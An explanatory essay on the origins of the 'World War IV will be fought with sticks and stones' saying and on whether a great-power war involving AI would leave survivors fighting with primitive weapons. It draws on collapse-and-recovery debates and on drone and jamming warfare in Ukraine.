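# AI, great-power war and whether later wars would be fought with primitive weapons

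## The saying about sticks and stones and the claims it contains

According to a well-known saying about nuclear war, nobody knows which weapons will be used in the third world war, but "World War IV will be fought with sticks and stones". Most people who repeat it credit the physicist Albert Einstein. The saying is a joking forecast that a war between the strongest states would do so much damage that the next generation of soldiers would have to fight with whatever they could find on the ground. Vladimir Putin quoted it as Einstein's in June 2018, according to TASS's *Putin stresses awareness of mutual destruction prevents third world war* (2018), and argued that knowing how such a war would end should deter states from starting one.

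The saying dates from the first years of the atomic bomb. The question here is whether it would hold for a great-power war in which artificial intelligence (AI) plays a large part. A great power is a state able to fight a large war far from home against any other state. In 1945 Einstein counted three: the United States, the Soviet Union and Great Britain. Today the great powers are mainly the United States, China and Russia. A great-power war is open, sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more great powers. The American, British and French missile strikes on Syria in April 2018 did not meet this definition, though Snopes, the fact-checking site, found that they prompted people to share the saying online again.

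### Who said it, and when

The earliest dated version of the saying is credited to an army lieutenant, not Einstein. According to a newspaper item from September 1946, reporters at Bikini, the Pacific atoll where the United States had just tested two atomic bombs, asked the lieutenant what weapons would be used in the next war. He didn't know, but said of the war after that one, "sure as hell, they'll be using spears!" Snopes reprints the item, which names Joe Laitin as the source of the story. Silver's *War Quote of the Day from Albert Einstein* (2026) cites the website Quote Investigator, which found that the item ran under the name of Walter Winchell, a widely read columnist. The line therefore reached print as second- or third-hand gossip, and nobody recorded the lieutenant's name.

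Newspapers linked the saying to Einstein six months later, in March 1947, when they described a dinner party at which friends asked him about the weapons of World War III. He thought for several minutes and said that he didn't know, but that there was no doubt about the weapons of World War IV. When a guest asked what those would be, he answered, "Stone spears." The reports that Snopes quotes don't name the host or any guest, and Snopes treats the story as anecdote.

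The best evidence dates from 1949, when the magazine *Liberal Judaism* printed "Einstein at 70", an interview by Alfred Werner. Alice Calaprice's *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein* (2011) gives Einstein's answer as "I can tell you what they'll use in the Fourth—rocks!" and cites the page of the typescript in the Einstein Archives. The quotation site WIST also has "rocks". Today in Science History's *World War III Quotes* cites the same interview through Calaprice's 2005 edition but prints the famous "sticks and stones". Either the 2005 edition had that wording or the website supplied it. The 2011 edition deserves more trust because it cites the typescript.

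Other people have also been credited with the line. Silver repeats a claim that General Omar Bradley said in 1949 that World War IV would be fought with bows and arrows. Today in Science History reports that Bradley told a Boston audience in November 1948 that the only complete assurance of surviving World War III was to halt it before it started, which is a different point and doesn't mention bows. Arthur Beeley, who directed an institute of world affairs at the University of Utah, also used the bows and arrows version and credited it to "some sage". Lewis, in *Sticks and Stones*, an editorial in *Philosophy Now*, lists President Harry Truman among the supposed authors. Another popular story is that Einstein wrote the line in a letter to Truman, but Calaprice's selection on war and the bomb, which runs year by year through Truman's presidency, includes no such letter.

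Einstein probably made a joke about rocks to an interviewer in 1949, but the dinner party story is hearsay. Snopes found no direct quotation from him that matches "sticks and stones". He is very unlikely to have invented the joke, because newspapers had printed a version of it in 1946.

### What Einstein predicted when he was not joking

The saying gets much of its authority from Einstein's name, but his other forecasts varied. In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, he wrote to Robert Hutchins that nations which insisted on unrestricted sovereignty would face still bigger wars, with "technologically more advanced weapons". That is close to the opposite of the saying. Weeks later he went further in an article for the *Atlantic Monthly*, which the *New Zealand Herald* reprinted. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, he supposed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of the people on Earth. He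 still did not expect it to wipe out civilisation, because enough people capable of thinking and enough books would remain to start again.

The words may not all be Einstein's own, because Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that the broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the article. But the *Herald* also printed, below the article, a statement Einstein issued to correct misreadings of it. He addressed the secret of the bomb but not the passage on recovery.

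By December 1947 he had changed his view. NZPA-Reuter's *Preventing Atomic War*, a news agency report, describes a film on atomic energy in which Einstein spoke the epilogue and predicted that civilisation would end within a few days of the outbreak of a general atomic war. In 1950 he warned on television that a successful hydrogen bomb would make it technically possible to annihilate all life on Earth. The hydrogen bomb's far greater power may explain the 1950 warning, but not the one from 1947. Einstein can be quoted in support of nearly any side of the question, so the joke about rocks doesn't settle it.

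The same Bikini tests that prompted the lieutenant's joke also produced a more careful forecast. The American military chiefs appointed a board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to evaluate the results. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947) gives the board's conclusion that atomic bombs, used in numbers, could demolish a nation's "social and economic structures" and prevent their re-establishment "for long periods of time". If an attacker added other weapons of mass destruction, such as disease-causing bacteria, the board thought it quite possible to depopulate vast areas and leave only traces of what people had built there. The board was describing damage to a nation or a region, not the whole world, and did not say it would last for ever. It made no prediction about what weapons the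 survivors would use.

### Four claims in a chain

The saying passes over those limits in a single sentence. Taken apart, it contains four claims, each of which could be false while the ones before it are true:

1. A great-power war happens.
2. The war causes collapse.
3. The collapse removes the capacity to make modern arms and keep them working.
4. People fight organised wars while that capacity is gone.

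Collapse here means a large and lasting fall in population, organisation and production. It excludes damage that a country repairs within a few years, and it excludes human extinction. In December 1947 the philosopher Bertrand Russell told an audience in London, according to NZPA-Reuter, that another world war with atomic bombs would probably end all life, human, animal and vegetable. If Russell was right, the saying is wrong, because nobody would be left to fight with sticks and stones. For the saying to hold, the war must ruin industry everywhere that matters but leave survivors who could fight again.

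Technological capacity is what a society can make and maintain with the people, knowledge, tools, energy and materials it has. A society may still own things it can no longer make. A town with ten thousand rifles and no way to produce cartridges has lost the capacity to arm itself with rifles, but it won't need to fight with spears until its ammunition runs out. Recovery is a collapsed society's return to roughly its former technological capacity.

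In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw these lines differently. They reserve the term "irreversible civilizational collapse" for cases where people permanently lose the means to restore a viable future, and they do not require a recovered civilisation to have today's technologies. That suits their subject, permanent loss, but the saying is about technology. A peaceful, well-fed farming society with no factories might count as recovered on their definition, yet it would fight any war with simple weapons.

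In the same paper, Sienicki and Sienicki set out chains of events that lead from an AI failure to a catastrophe, and insist that each arrow in a chain "requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument". That rule applies here too. Proof that a nuclear war would be terrible supports the second claim and perhaps a little of the third, but has no bearing on the fourth.

Probability theory gives a way to keep the links apart. The chance that the whole saying comes true is

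P(war) × P(collapse given war) × P(capacity lost given collapse) × P(organised war while it is lost)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. The formula holds whether or not the steps are independent, as long as each factor is conditional on every step before it.

This example uses invented numbers, not estimates. Suppose the chance of a great-power war over some period is 0.2. Suppose also that such a war would cause collapse with probability 0.3, that a collapse would remove the capacity for modern arms with probability 0.3, and that people would fight an organised war before that capacity returned with probability 0.5. Multiplying the first two probabilities gives 0.06, the first three give 0.018, and all four give 0.009, or nine chances in a thousand. The result is much smaller than any of the inputs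 because all four things must happen.

The first factor can be dropped if the question is what would follow a great-power war, rather than whether one will happen. With the invented numbers, the probability is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045, or about one in twenty-two. For the saying to be more likely than not to come true after such a war, the three remaining factors would have to average roughly 0.8 each. The saying is worded more strongly still, with no doubt about World War IV.

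The method gives too low an answer if the estimator bases the later links on all great-power wars instead of only the worst ones, which cause collapse. Suppose that thirty of a hundred great-power wars cause collapse, and that nine of those thirty destroy the capacity to make modern arms. The third link should then be nine out of thirty, or 0.3. An estimator who considers all hundred wars will instead use 0.09. The second link has already excluded the seventy milder wars, so this counts their mildness twice and lowers the total from 0.009 to 0.0027.

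The fourth link also depends on timing. If survivors rebuild their arms industry in thirty years and the next organised war comes after sixty, the saying is wrong, even if the ruin was complete. Organised war also means more than raids for food. Taken literally, a world war with rocks is close to a contradiction, because states that could send armies across oceans would have kept far more than rocks. The charitable reading is that later wars, whatever their size, would be fought with primitive weapons.

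### Five weapon levels

"Primitive" also needs a definition, since versions of the saying name different weapons. Rocks and stone spears need no metal, but arrows for a bow may have iron heads, which take a smith to make. The rough scale below is meant only for this question and is not an established one among historians.

| Level | Arms | Example | What making them takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wood and stone | Sharpened stake, slung stone | Materials at hand |
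| 2 | Forged metal and bows | Sword, longbow with iron-tipped arrows | Ore or scrap, charcoal, a smith |
| 3 | Craft-made gunpowder arms | Flintlock musket | A gunsmith, saltpetre, sulphur |
| 4 | Factory-made firearms, artillery and engines | Machine gun, tank, propeller-driven bomber | Steelworks, machine tools, fuel, chemical plants |
| 5 | Arms that depend on microchips and networks | Guided missile, networked drone | All of the above, plus chip factories and working communications |

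A society's level is set by the best weapons it can make and maintain in quantity, though armies usually carry a mixture. Any move down the scale is a reversion. Read strictly, the saying predicts a fall to level 1, though a generous reading would accept level 2. A fall from level 5 to level 4 would be an enormous loss, but it would leave the survivors with roughly the armaments of 1945, which are far more advanced than sticks and stones. Armies can also revert by agreement, or during a war when countermeasures defeat their best equipment, but the saying is about the war afterwards.

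Nuclear weapons belong at level 4. The bombs of 1945 were finished more than a decade before anyone made a microchip, but they did need industry on a vast scale. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put the price at two billion dollars, as much as nine days of the war cost. So a country that lost all its chip factories but kept its heavy industry could still build the weapon that gave rise to the saying.

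### Where AI enters the chain

AI bears directly on the first three links. It may change the chance of war, for instance through systems that advise commanders or leave them less time to decide. It may also change how much a war destroys, both through weapons and through what societies have come to rely on. Sienicki and Sienicki note that when essential institutions share the same models and infrastructure, they may fail together instead of one at a time. They also reject the simple rule that more capable AI means more danger, and the third link illustrates why. Survivors with a working AI model could ask it how to smelt iron or mix gunpowder, which might shorten the gap considerably. But they would need electricity and intact chips to run it, and people who had relied on machines for such knowledge would be worse off without them than their grandparents would have been.

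## Two opposed answers: lasting ruin or rapid recovery

In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) imagines a great-power war in which a country sees that it is losing a race to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and attacks out of fear. The war escalates until a large share of the world's nuclear weapons have exploded over cities. Soot from the fires darkens and cools the Earth (nuclear winter), and the population quickly falls below one billion.

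The weapons survivors would use in later wars depend on whether they could rebuild industry, and how soon. Some writers think the ruin would last forever or almost forever. Others think the survivors would rebuild, or that some countries would never lose their industry.

### Hoyle's single chance

The British astronomer Fred Hoyle argued for lasting ruin in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964, p. 61; reproduced in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*). He rejected the idea that some other species would take over if humans fail on Earth, because humans have used up, or soon will use up, the resources it would need. "With coal gone, oil gone, high-grade metallic ores gone", he wrote, no species, however competent, could climb from primitive conditions to high technology. He called this "a one-shot affair" and thought the same would hold on other planets.

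The usual reasoning for this is that early industry took the shallow coal and the rich ores first. The remaining deposits are deeper or poorer, and extracting them takes pumps, drills and heavy machinery, so people who had lost their industry would need its products to rebuild it.

Hoyle's argument applies to any war that kills enough people to reduce the survivors to primitive conditions. It holds even if they keep all their technical knowledge, because they can't run a blast furnace without fuel. But it assumes that nothing can replace the coal and oil. Hoyle (1977) later defended something close to this, arguing that the technology to tap the sun, wind or waves on a large enough scale did not exist and that only nuclear fission could meet society's needs. However, that was a judgement about running a whole modern society in the 1970s rather than restarting a small one.

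Hoyle's argument also supports the saying about sticks and stones less than it seems to. It applies only to people whose civilization has collapsed completely. Smiths made iron with charcoal for more than two thousand years before the age of coal, so a world without coal could still have swords and probably muskets. And Hoyle was writing about a successor species, which might appear long after the metal in our buildings had rusted away. Human survivors would find much of the metal from those high-grade ores in the ruins, already refined. If Hoyle is right, later wars might stay at level 2 or 3 of the weapon scale for good, but not at level 1.

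### Kemp's ladder

Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at the University of Cambridge, has a different reason for expecting the ruin to last. In his 2019 BBC article *Are We on the Road to Civilization Collapse?*, he compares civilisation to a badly built ladder whose rungs each drop away once climbed. A fall from the lower rungs does little harm, but any fall from high enough up is fatal. Nuclear war, he wrote, could mean extinction or "a permanent catapult back to the Stone Age".

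Kemp (2025) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that collapse was often a blessing for ordinary people, because the states that fell had depended on taking from them. On the podcast *The Great Simplification* (2025), he said that people in the lands of the Western Roman Empire grew taller and healthier after it fell. His pessimism therefore depends on the modern world being different, and on page 8 of the book he writes that the future of collapse "looks far grimmer than the past".

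He measures the difference in several ways. The average European now uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, including heating, electricity and construction as well as food, while an ice-age hunter-gatherer used about 4,000. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. More than half of all people live in cities, and past collapses hit cities much harder than the countryside. Wismayer explains in *Humanity’s Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, that Kemp regards today's states as parts of a single connected system, the "Global Goliath". Goliath is Kemp's name for a society in which some people dominate others through violence.

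These figures show how far people could fall, but they are a poor guide to where the fall would stop. A European who lost nine-tenths of that energy would still have 23,000 calories a day, nearly six times the hunter-gatherer's share. The ladder argument has the same weakness, because it is persuasive only if nothing survives at an intermediate level to stop the fall, and those who expect a rapid recovery think something would.

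The stronger part of the case for lasting ruin is that production now depends on many different specialists. The mechanic who looks after a town's water pump can fit a new bearing but can't make one. The bearing comes from a factory that needs a particular steel, accurate grinding machines and steady electricity, and the people who provide those couldn't do the mechanic's job either. In ordinary times this hardly matters, because a mechanic whose supplier fails can order from another. After a great-power war, the supplier, its competitors, the port and the bank that handled the payment might all stop working in the same month, and the town could lose its water even if it still had a skilled mechanic and the war hadn't damaged the pump.

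Some invented numbers show how quickly such gaps add up. Suppose that an arms factory needs ten inputs, and that after the war each one has a 0.9 chance of being available. If the inputs fail independently of one another, the chance of having all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Now give the factory a second, independent source for each input. Both sources of any one input fail together only one time in a hundred, so the chance of having all ten rises to

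0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Trade normally provides that second source. But if whatever destroys one source always destroys the other, the second adds nothing and the chance goes back to 0.35. The two sides could agree on every factory's chance of surviving and still disagree about how much a second source helps, because one expects failures to happen together and the other expects them to be scattered.

Past societies in crisis usually had neighbours who were better off. Stephen Davies, head of education at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, writes that severe crises used to stay within particular parts of the planet, even when several happened at once, whereas the modern world has global ones. A better-off neighbour can send food, replacement parts such as bearings and, perhaps more importantly, people who still know how to do the work.

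Skills can be lost even in peacetime. Palladium's *Why Civilizations Collapse* (2024) gives the example of FOGBANK, a classified material that the United States uses in making nuclear weapons. Government staff knew how to make it in the 1980s, but when the National Nuclear Security Administration needed it again, re-engineering it took ten years and millions of dollars. This is worrying because the agency had laboratories and suppliers that survivors of a nuclear war would lack. But the agency was trying to reproduce one obscure material exactly, while survivors who wanted explosives could use any that worked.

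### Jacobsen's hunter-gatherers

The American journalist Annie Jacobsen takes the saying almost literally. In *Nuclear War* (2024), she quotes it and then describes survivors who must hunt and gather, though almost nobody alive today has the skills. They are malnourished and sick, and live mostly underground to escape the cold and dark. The small groups that remain have children with close relatives. "With time, after a nuclear war, all present-day knowledge will be gone", she writes. She cites the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought the human population could conceivably fall to prehistoric levels or below.

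The war in Jacobsen's book begins with a surprise North Korean attack on Washington and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California, and it is over within 72 minutes, according to Collina's (2024) review, *When the World Ends in 72 Minutes*. The aftermath lasts far longer, and SuperSummary's study guide, *Nuclear War*, describes a chapter set 24,000 years later. In that chapter, Jacobsen compares the remains of our world to an ancient site in Turkey that lay hidden under a hill until an archaeologist recognised it in 1994. People who came across our ruins would have no idea how we had destroyed ourselves.

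Jacobsen's own figures don't support a return to hunting and gathering. In an article for Penguin (2024), her publisher, she cites climate modelling in which five billion people die, which would leave about three billion. Before farming, the whole world probably held only a few million people, so roughly 999 in every thousand survivors would also have to die for the population to fall to prehistoric levels. Wild food won't feed three billion people, so they would have to farm or starve. Even Kemp, who admires much about hunter-gatherer life, told Wismayer that going back to it would take "multiple planet Earths".

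Jacobsen's ending therefore requires a second wave of deaths, in which farming fails almost everywhere for years. Sagan's "conceivably" allows for that possibility, but Jacobsen is much too confident when she says flatly that all knowledge will be gone. Her book is a scenario, so it can show that these events are possible but not that they are likely.

### The case for recovery

People who expect recovery point to those survivors and what they would inherit. Einstein made the argument briefly in 1945, when he expected enough thinking people and enough books to remain. The philosopher William MacAskill develops it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he argues that civilisation would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed the great majority of people. The survivors would start ahead of the first farmers because they would have crops and livestock bred over thousands of years,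 along with tools, buildings and written instructions for much of what they had lost.

MacAskill does worry about coal. One reason he gives for leaving some of the easily mined coal in the ground is that people might need it to rebuild. So he accepts part of Hoyle's premise but rejects his conclusion.

OscarD reports that MacAskill is less hopeful about politics and, in work from 2025, expects values in general, and democracy in particular, to be worse after a collapse. OscarD disagrees, though with a good deal of uncertainty, and thinks a society that survived one would quite likely be democratic. Whether it was democratic would have little bearing on its weapons, since a dictatorship can also make machine guns.

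Lewis Dartnell treats recovery as a practical problem in *The Knowledge*, a manual for rebuilding the world after an apocalypse. Survivors would at first live off leftover supplies while they relearned farming, simple chemistry and metalwork. With instructions, they could skip centuries of trial and error. The plan works only if copies of the book survive and readers have enough food to spare time for experiments. Dartnell doesn't oppose the gloomier view, and a Penguin page for Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* quotes him calling it "absolutely essential reading".

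*Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) summarises a 2019 talk in which the philosopher Karim Jebari concluded that farming would probably return after a collapse, but industry might not. Many societies took up farming independently, but only one arrived at industrialisation and mass production. China and Bengal had most of the ingredients that historians usually list, including capital-intensive manufacturing, but industrialisation didn't happen there. Jebari therefore considered it something of a "lucky shot". If he is right, survivors could get stuck at level 2 or 3 even with plenty of coal.

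MichaelA speculates that once one society had industrialised, its methods reached the others within decades, leaving them no time to industrialise independently. If so, we can infer very little from the fact that industrialisation arose independently only once. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why China and Bengal, which had the ingredients before Britain industrialised, didn't do so first.

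David Manheim makes a stronger objection in the comments on MichaelA's post. He argues that earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress in a given area was possible. People who grew up among the remains of aircraft and phone masts would know that flight and instant communication are possible, so unless almost all knowledge disappeared, they would be copying rather than inventing. Another commenter, Gavin Taylor, replies that knowledge may not be enough. Small groups of subsistence farmers might be too few to support much technology, and their books could rot before anyone could use them.

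In a comment quoted in the same discussion, Ben Garfinkel argues that permanent collapse is unlikely because people recovered from major collapses such as the fall of Rome "after a couple thousand years", though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to hold a firm view. For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, a two-thousand-year recovery is only a delay, but it would leave ample time for World War IV and many later wars to be fought with bows or muskets.

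Adam Van Buskirk argues that recovery would be quick as well as likely. In Palladium's *Collapse Won’t Reset Society* (2022), he notes that English courts kept sitting through most of the Black Death and that Berlin's essential services were largely working again by 1946. He thinks a nuclear war could be similar. He cites US government estimates of 13 to 34 million deaths from an exchange of 3,000 warheads, with many more to follow from hunger and lack of medical care. Even if a tenth or a fifth of the population died and the damage matched Germany's in 1945, he thinks modern states could probably absorb the shock. People in undamaged cities might post on Twitter while living on gruel, and Americans would be filing tax returns within a year or two. He suspects the biggest problem would be workers abandoning their jobs, and that governments would respond by making work compulsory.

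Van Buskirk and Jacobsen describe very different wars. Her estimate of five billion deaths is about 150 times his upper figure for the exchange itself. He allows for food shortages but leaves out nuclear winter, on which her estimate depends. His conclusion may well follow from his assumptions, so the disagreement is about whether those assumptions are right.

Van Buskirk also concedes an important exception. At the end of the Bronze Age, the trading states of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed together, and Greece stagnated for nearly four centuries. He thinks this happened because the regions could no longer make up for one another's shortages, which is very close to the mechanism Kemp fears. He replies that trade eventually returned. That is true, but a similar delay after a modern collapse could leave survivors without steelworks for centuries.

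Both writers cite Somalia. Kemp notes in his book that within a decade of the Somali state's fall in 1991, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent. Van Buskirk mentions that even Somalia has mobile phone service, as a sign of how hardy such networks are. But Somalis could buy phones from factories in countries that hadn't collapsed. The example shows how well people can live without a government when the rest of the world is working, but it doesn't show what would happen if the rest of the world had stopped too.

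### Countries outside the fighting

The optimists' best argument is that a great-power war would presumably not strike every country. A country that nobody bombed might keep its universities, workshops and army. It would face hunger and the loss of imports, but it wouldn't have to rebuild from nothing. Martin (2024), in *Resilience and resistance*, thinks that much of the world's population could survive a nuclear war and the nuclear winter after it, and that conventional ideas of Armageddon may have kept the peace movement from seeing this. He wants people to plan for survival partly because he thinks it could strengthen resistance to nuclear weapons, so expecting survivors needn't lead to complacency about the war.

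The saying holds only if industry fails everywhere that matters. A single country that kept its factories could prove it wrong by equipping its own soldiers with rifles and selling rifles to others. Pessimists answer that no country today makes everything it needs, so one that escaped the bombs could still lose its industry when imports stopped. How far its industry declined would depend on what the country could make by simpler methods.

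### The same death toll, different outcomes

Two people could agree on how many would die and still disagree about whether recovery would be rapid. Imagine a world of ten equal regions in which a war kills 60 per cent of the population. In one version, six regions lose everybody and the other four lose nobody. Those four keep their workforces and factories but lose most of their trading partners. In another version, every region loses 60 per cent of its people. Every factory is then short of staff, every region is hungry, and none has a surplus to send elsewhere. People who expect rapid recovery tend to picture something like the first version, while Kemp's single connected system looks more like the second.

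Recovery also depends on how people die. Blast and fire kill workers and destroy their workshops. Famine leaves machines and libraries standing, so the survivors have more metal and books per head than people had before the war. But starving people eat their seed grain and plough animals, and they leave the cities where the machines are.

The number of survivors doesn't determine the level of their weapons either. Three billion people is about the world's population in 1960, when the great powers had jet bombers and hydrogen bombs. One billion, the ceiling in OscarD's scenario, is about the population of the early nineteenth century, when armies fought with muskets and cannon. These comparisons aren't forecasts, because the people of 1960 had supply lines and training suited to their numbers, while survivors would have pieces of a system built for eight billion. Still, the world has had enough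 people for gunpowder armies in every century since the Middle Ages, so a fall to one billion would not be enough on its own to return armies to spears.

### The questions in dispute

The two sides part over four questions:

- How much would the war destroy, and would the damage reach every industrial country or leave some of them working?
- When past societies collapsed, did people lose the ability to make things, or mainly their governments and their trade? And how good a guide are those cases to a world whose countries depend on one another for parts, fuel and food?
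- Which weapons would outlast the war, and how long could survivors keep them supplied and in repair?
- Could survivors restart industry with the fuel, metal and knowledge left to them, and could they do it before the next organised war?

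## The view that armies revert to simple weapons while the war is still going on

Jacobsen and Kemp expect people to lose modern weapons after a war has ruined industry. A third view is that armies could revert to simple weapons without any collapse. Each side would disable the other's electronics, and both would keep fighting with whatever still worked. The Gulf News opinion article *Why drones cannot beat sticks and stones* criticises an assumption behind the saying, that military technology is a "one-way ratchet" until people knock themselves back into the Stone Age.

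Casey Christie, who runs a private security and intelligence firm in London, gives the fullest statement of this position in *Future War Will Be Fought with Sticks and Stones* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). Christie argues that modern armies depend on satellite navigation, data links and computerised supply, and that an enemy who can disrupt those doesn't need to outgun them. The enemy could use jamming, hacking, beams that bring down whole swarms of drones, and electromagnetic pulse (EMP) weapons, which release a burst of energy that can burn out unprotected circuits. A war between major powers would probably open with cyberattacks, strikes on satellites and EMP detonations. After that, the advantage would pass to soldiers who had practised fighting without electronics.

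Despite the title, Christie says that this is "not a future of true primitive warfare". The soldiers would have paper maps, rifles and hand-loaded artillery. These weapons are level 4, so even if Christie is right about everything, armies would drop one step on the scale during World War III.

Christie calls the return to older methods a "logical outcome" of how warfare develops, but ends the essay by calling it a contingency that may never come to pass. The weaker claim, that armies should train for the loss of their networks, is hard to dispute. The stronger claim, that armies will return to older methods, holds only if the countermeasures affect both sides about equally and stay ahead of engineers' efforts to get around them. The war in Ukraine, Christie's main evidence, is a good place to check both conditions.

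### Field telephones and spades

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio and satellite navigation along the front. Christie writes that Ukrainian units use runners, paper maps and wired field telephones because the Russians so often intercept or disable their radios. According to an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, the Ukrainians were able to switch to runners when Russia invaded in 2022, and had been preparing for jamming since Russia's first attack in 2014.

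An older report, BBC's *Ukraine war*, describes a mortar team from Ukraine's 28th Brigade that used a wind-up phone whenever it was about to fire, because the Russians couldn't listen in on the cable. The same men also had satellites, smartphones and tablets to help them communicate and find targets. The phone had replaced newer equipment only for short calls between neighbouring trenches.

Wires can even help an army use its advanced weapons. Breaking Defense points out that a force that sends little by radio can jam every frequency at the front without cutting off its own units.

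Figures from Josiah Turner, a US Army captain, count against Christie's view, although they at first seem to support it. According to Turner (2026), in *Tactical Communication Survivability in the Hyper-Lethal Battlespace*, a strike can follow as little as three minutes after detection, which makes communications equipment a critical liability. Turner puts the monthly losses in Ukraine at more than 3,000 Motorola radios and 300 terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. An army can lose radios at that rate, some 36,000 a year, only if it keeps buying and using them instead of mostly going back to runners.

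Soldiers also use simple methods to keep complicated tools working. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* describes how SpaceX changed Starlink's software to resist Russian jamming while Ukrainian soldiers put the dishes in holes in the ground. A jammer needs a line of sight to its target, so a hole in the right place blocks the jamming signal.

Digging matters for survival too. Maurin (2026), in *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, calls the spade and the pick the infantryman's most valuable tools in the Donbas, where much of the fighting takes place. In January 2025, Maurin's platoon of volunteers went to hold two positions in a tree line near Pokrovsk. One was a large open trench whose location the Russians already knew. The first eight men to enter it were out of action in less than a day, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes. The other position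 was two holes in the undergrowth with three riflemen in each, and it held for ten days against the same assault.

Besides spades, those six riflemen had two radios. A drone brought them ammunition and water, and other drones and artillery struck the Russians as they advanced. Maurin concludes that the holes worked because they hid the men from aerial observation. This is one soldier's account of one fight, but the spades, like the mortar team's telephone, were old tools added to modern equipment.

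### Horses, nets and lone soldiers

Some equipment has disappeared from parts of the front. Terajima (2026), in *No tanks, lone soldiers*, reports that drones have made tanks a rare sight and that Russian assaults now rely on soldiers moving alone. Russian troops have also attacked on motorcycles and occasionally on horses. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Cavalry Assault Ends With Horse Shot by Its Own Rider* gives an account by Ukraine's 42nd Brigade of one mounted attack, in which a rider shot his own horse after a mine went off and a Ukrainian drone hit a soldier. UNITED24 is run by the Ukrainian state, which has an interest in publicising an enemy's humiliation, so the story is poor evidence of how common cavalry is.

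In these attacks the simple tool did replace the advanced one, since a man on a horse or a motorcycle does the job an armoured vehicle used to do. But the reason is the opposite of Christie's. The tanks' electronics still worked, but drones could find and destroy the tanks so reliably that it made more sense to send something small, fast and cheap. The tank is level 4 on the weapon scale and the drone is level 5, so the more advanced weapon displaced the older one.

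The same is true of the nets that both armies hang over supply roads and the shotguns that soldiers carry to shoot down small drones. Armies wouldn't need the nets if jamming had grounded the drones. Myre (2026), in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*, describes a band 10 to 20 miles wide along the front where most casualties happen and drone technology changes constantly. Soldiers there stay in dugouts and barely move by day because they are hiding from cameras, although their life may look like that of soldiers in 1916.

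### Drones that jammers can't stop

Ordinary attack drones depend on a radio link, which lets the pilot see through the drone's camera and steer it remotely. A jammer that drowns out the signal cuts off the pilot's view. Engineers on both sides found two main ways around jamming.

One is a cable of optical fibre, a glass thread as thin as fishing line, which the drone unwinds from a spool in flight. Pictures and commands travel along the fibre as light. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes a workshop in the Donetsk region that builds and repairs such drones, which are much harder to detect or jam because they send no radio signal. The cable works on the same principle as the mortar team's field telephone and has the same drawbacks, since it can snag or break and the drone can fly only as far as the spool allows.

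The other way is to put AI on the drone. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software on a small onboard computer tracks it and steers towards it. If a jammer cuts the link during the last few hundred metres, the drone can still finish the attack. Ifri (2026), a report from the French Institute of International Relations, puts the rise of autonomous warfare first among eight groups of technologies that have emerged or developed in the war. Jamming is a large part of the reason, because the less a pilot can rely on the link, the more an army gains from a weapon that works without one.

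This weakens the strong version of Christie's argument. Christie is right that every military breakthrough produces a countermeasure, but countermeasures also lead to new breakthroughs. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that dense air defences and electronic warfare had for about three years kept both sides from using aircraft or drones to cut off supplies behind the front. Those defences didn't make either side revert to simple weapons, and in 2025 Russian units adapted their drones and began cutting off supplies.

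The most ambitious new machines still fail often. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes a Ukrainian assault by ground robots without infantry, which Russian drones stopped. Axe expects the failure to matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Like jamming, a shortage of soldiers pushes armies toward new machines. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines increasingly hold the front for an outnumbered Ukrainian army.

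An army that mixes old and new tools well may have an edge over one that relies on only one kind. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how a small group of Ukrainian units that had done disproportionately well combined the tools available to them. RUSI warns that most units don't operate this way.

### When one army loses its network

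Something close to the switch that Christie fears has also been used in Ukraine, though by a company and not an enemy. Russian units had been using Starlink terminals to receive orders and fly drones. On 5 February 2026, SpaceX cut off terminals that weren't registered in Ukraine, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. The Insider reports that Ukrainian forces then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, in their most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. *Ukraine Advances in Zaporizhzhia After Russian Troops Lose Starlink Access* (Hancock, 2026) reports that a senior NATO official also linked the gains to the loss of Starlink.

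The loss of the network was probably not the only cause, and OSW reports that Russian troops advanced elsewhere in the same period, taking more of Kostiantynivka and regaining ground around Kupiansk. Still, the episode supports Christie's view that modern units can fight badly when their links go down. Only one army had lost its links, which counts against the prediction that both sides will then meet as equals with rifles and maps.

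The Russians didn't revert to primitive communications either when they lost Starlink. In *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces*, a Ukrainian soldier told the BBC that the Russians in his area had begun to use radio. The Insider expected them to lay cables for broadband. Both are worse than Starlink but far more advanced than sending messengers on foot.

The Ukrainians had a similar shock in October. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that on 14 October their drones began to lose their satellite connection above 160 kilometres an hour, and several operations failed. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, and a day later it rose again. Sources cited by Western media blamed the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with Ukraine's president. Kuragina (2026), in *Tethered to Starlink*, credits the Starlink connection with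 letting Ukrainian drones hit moving vehicles up to hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

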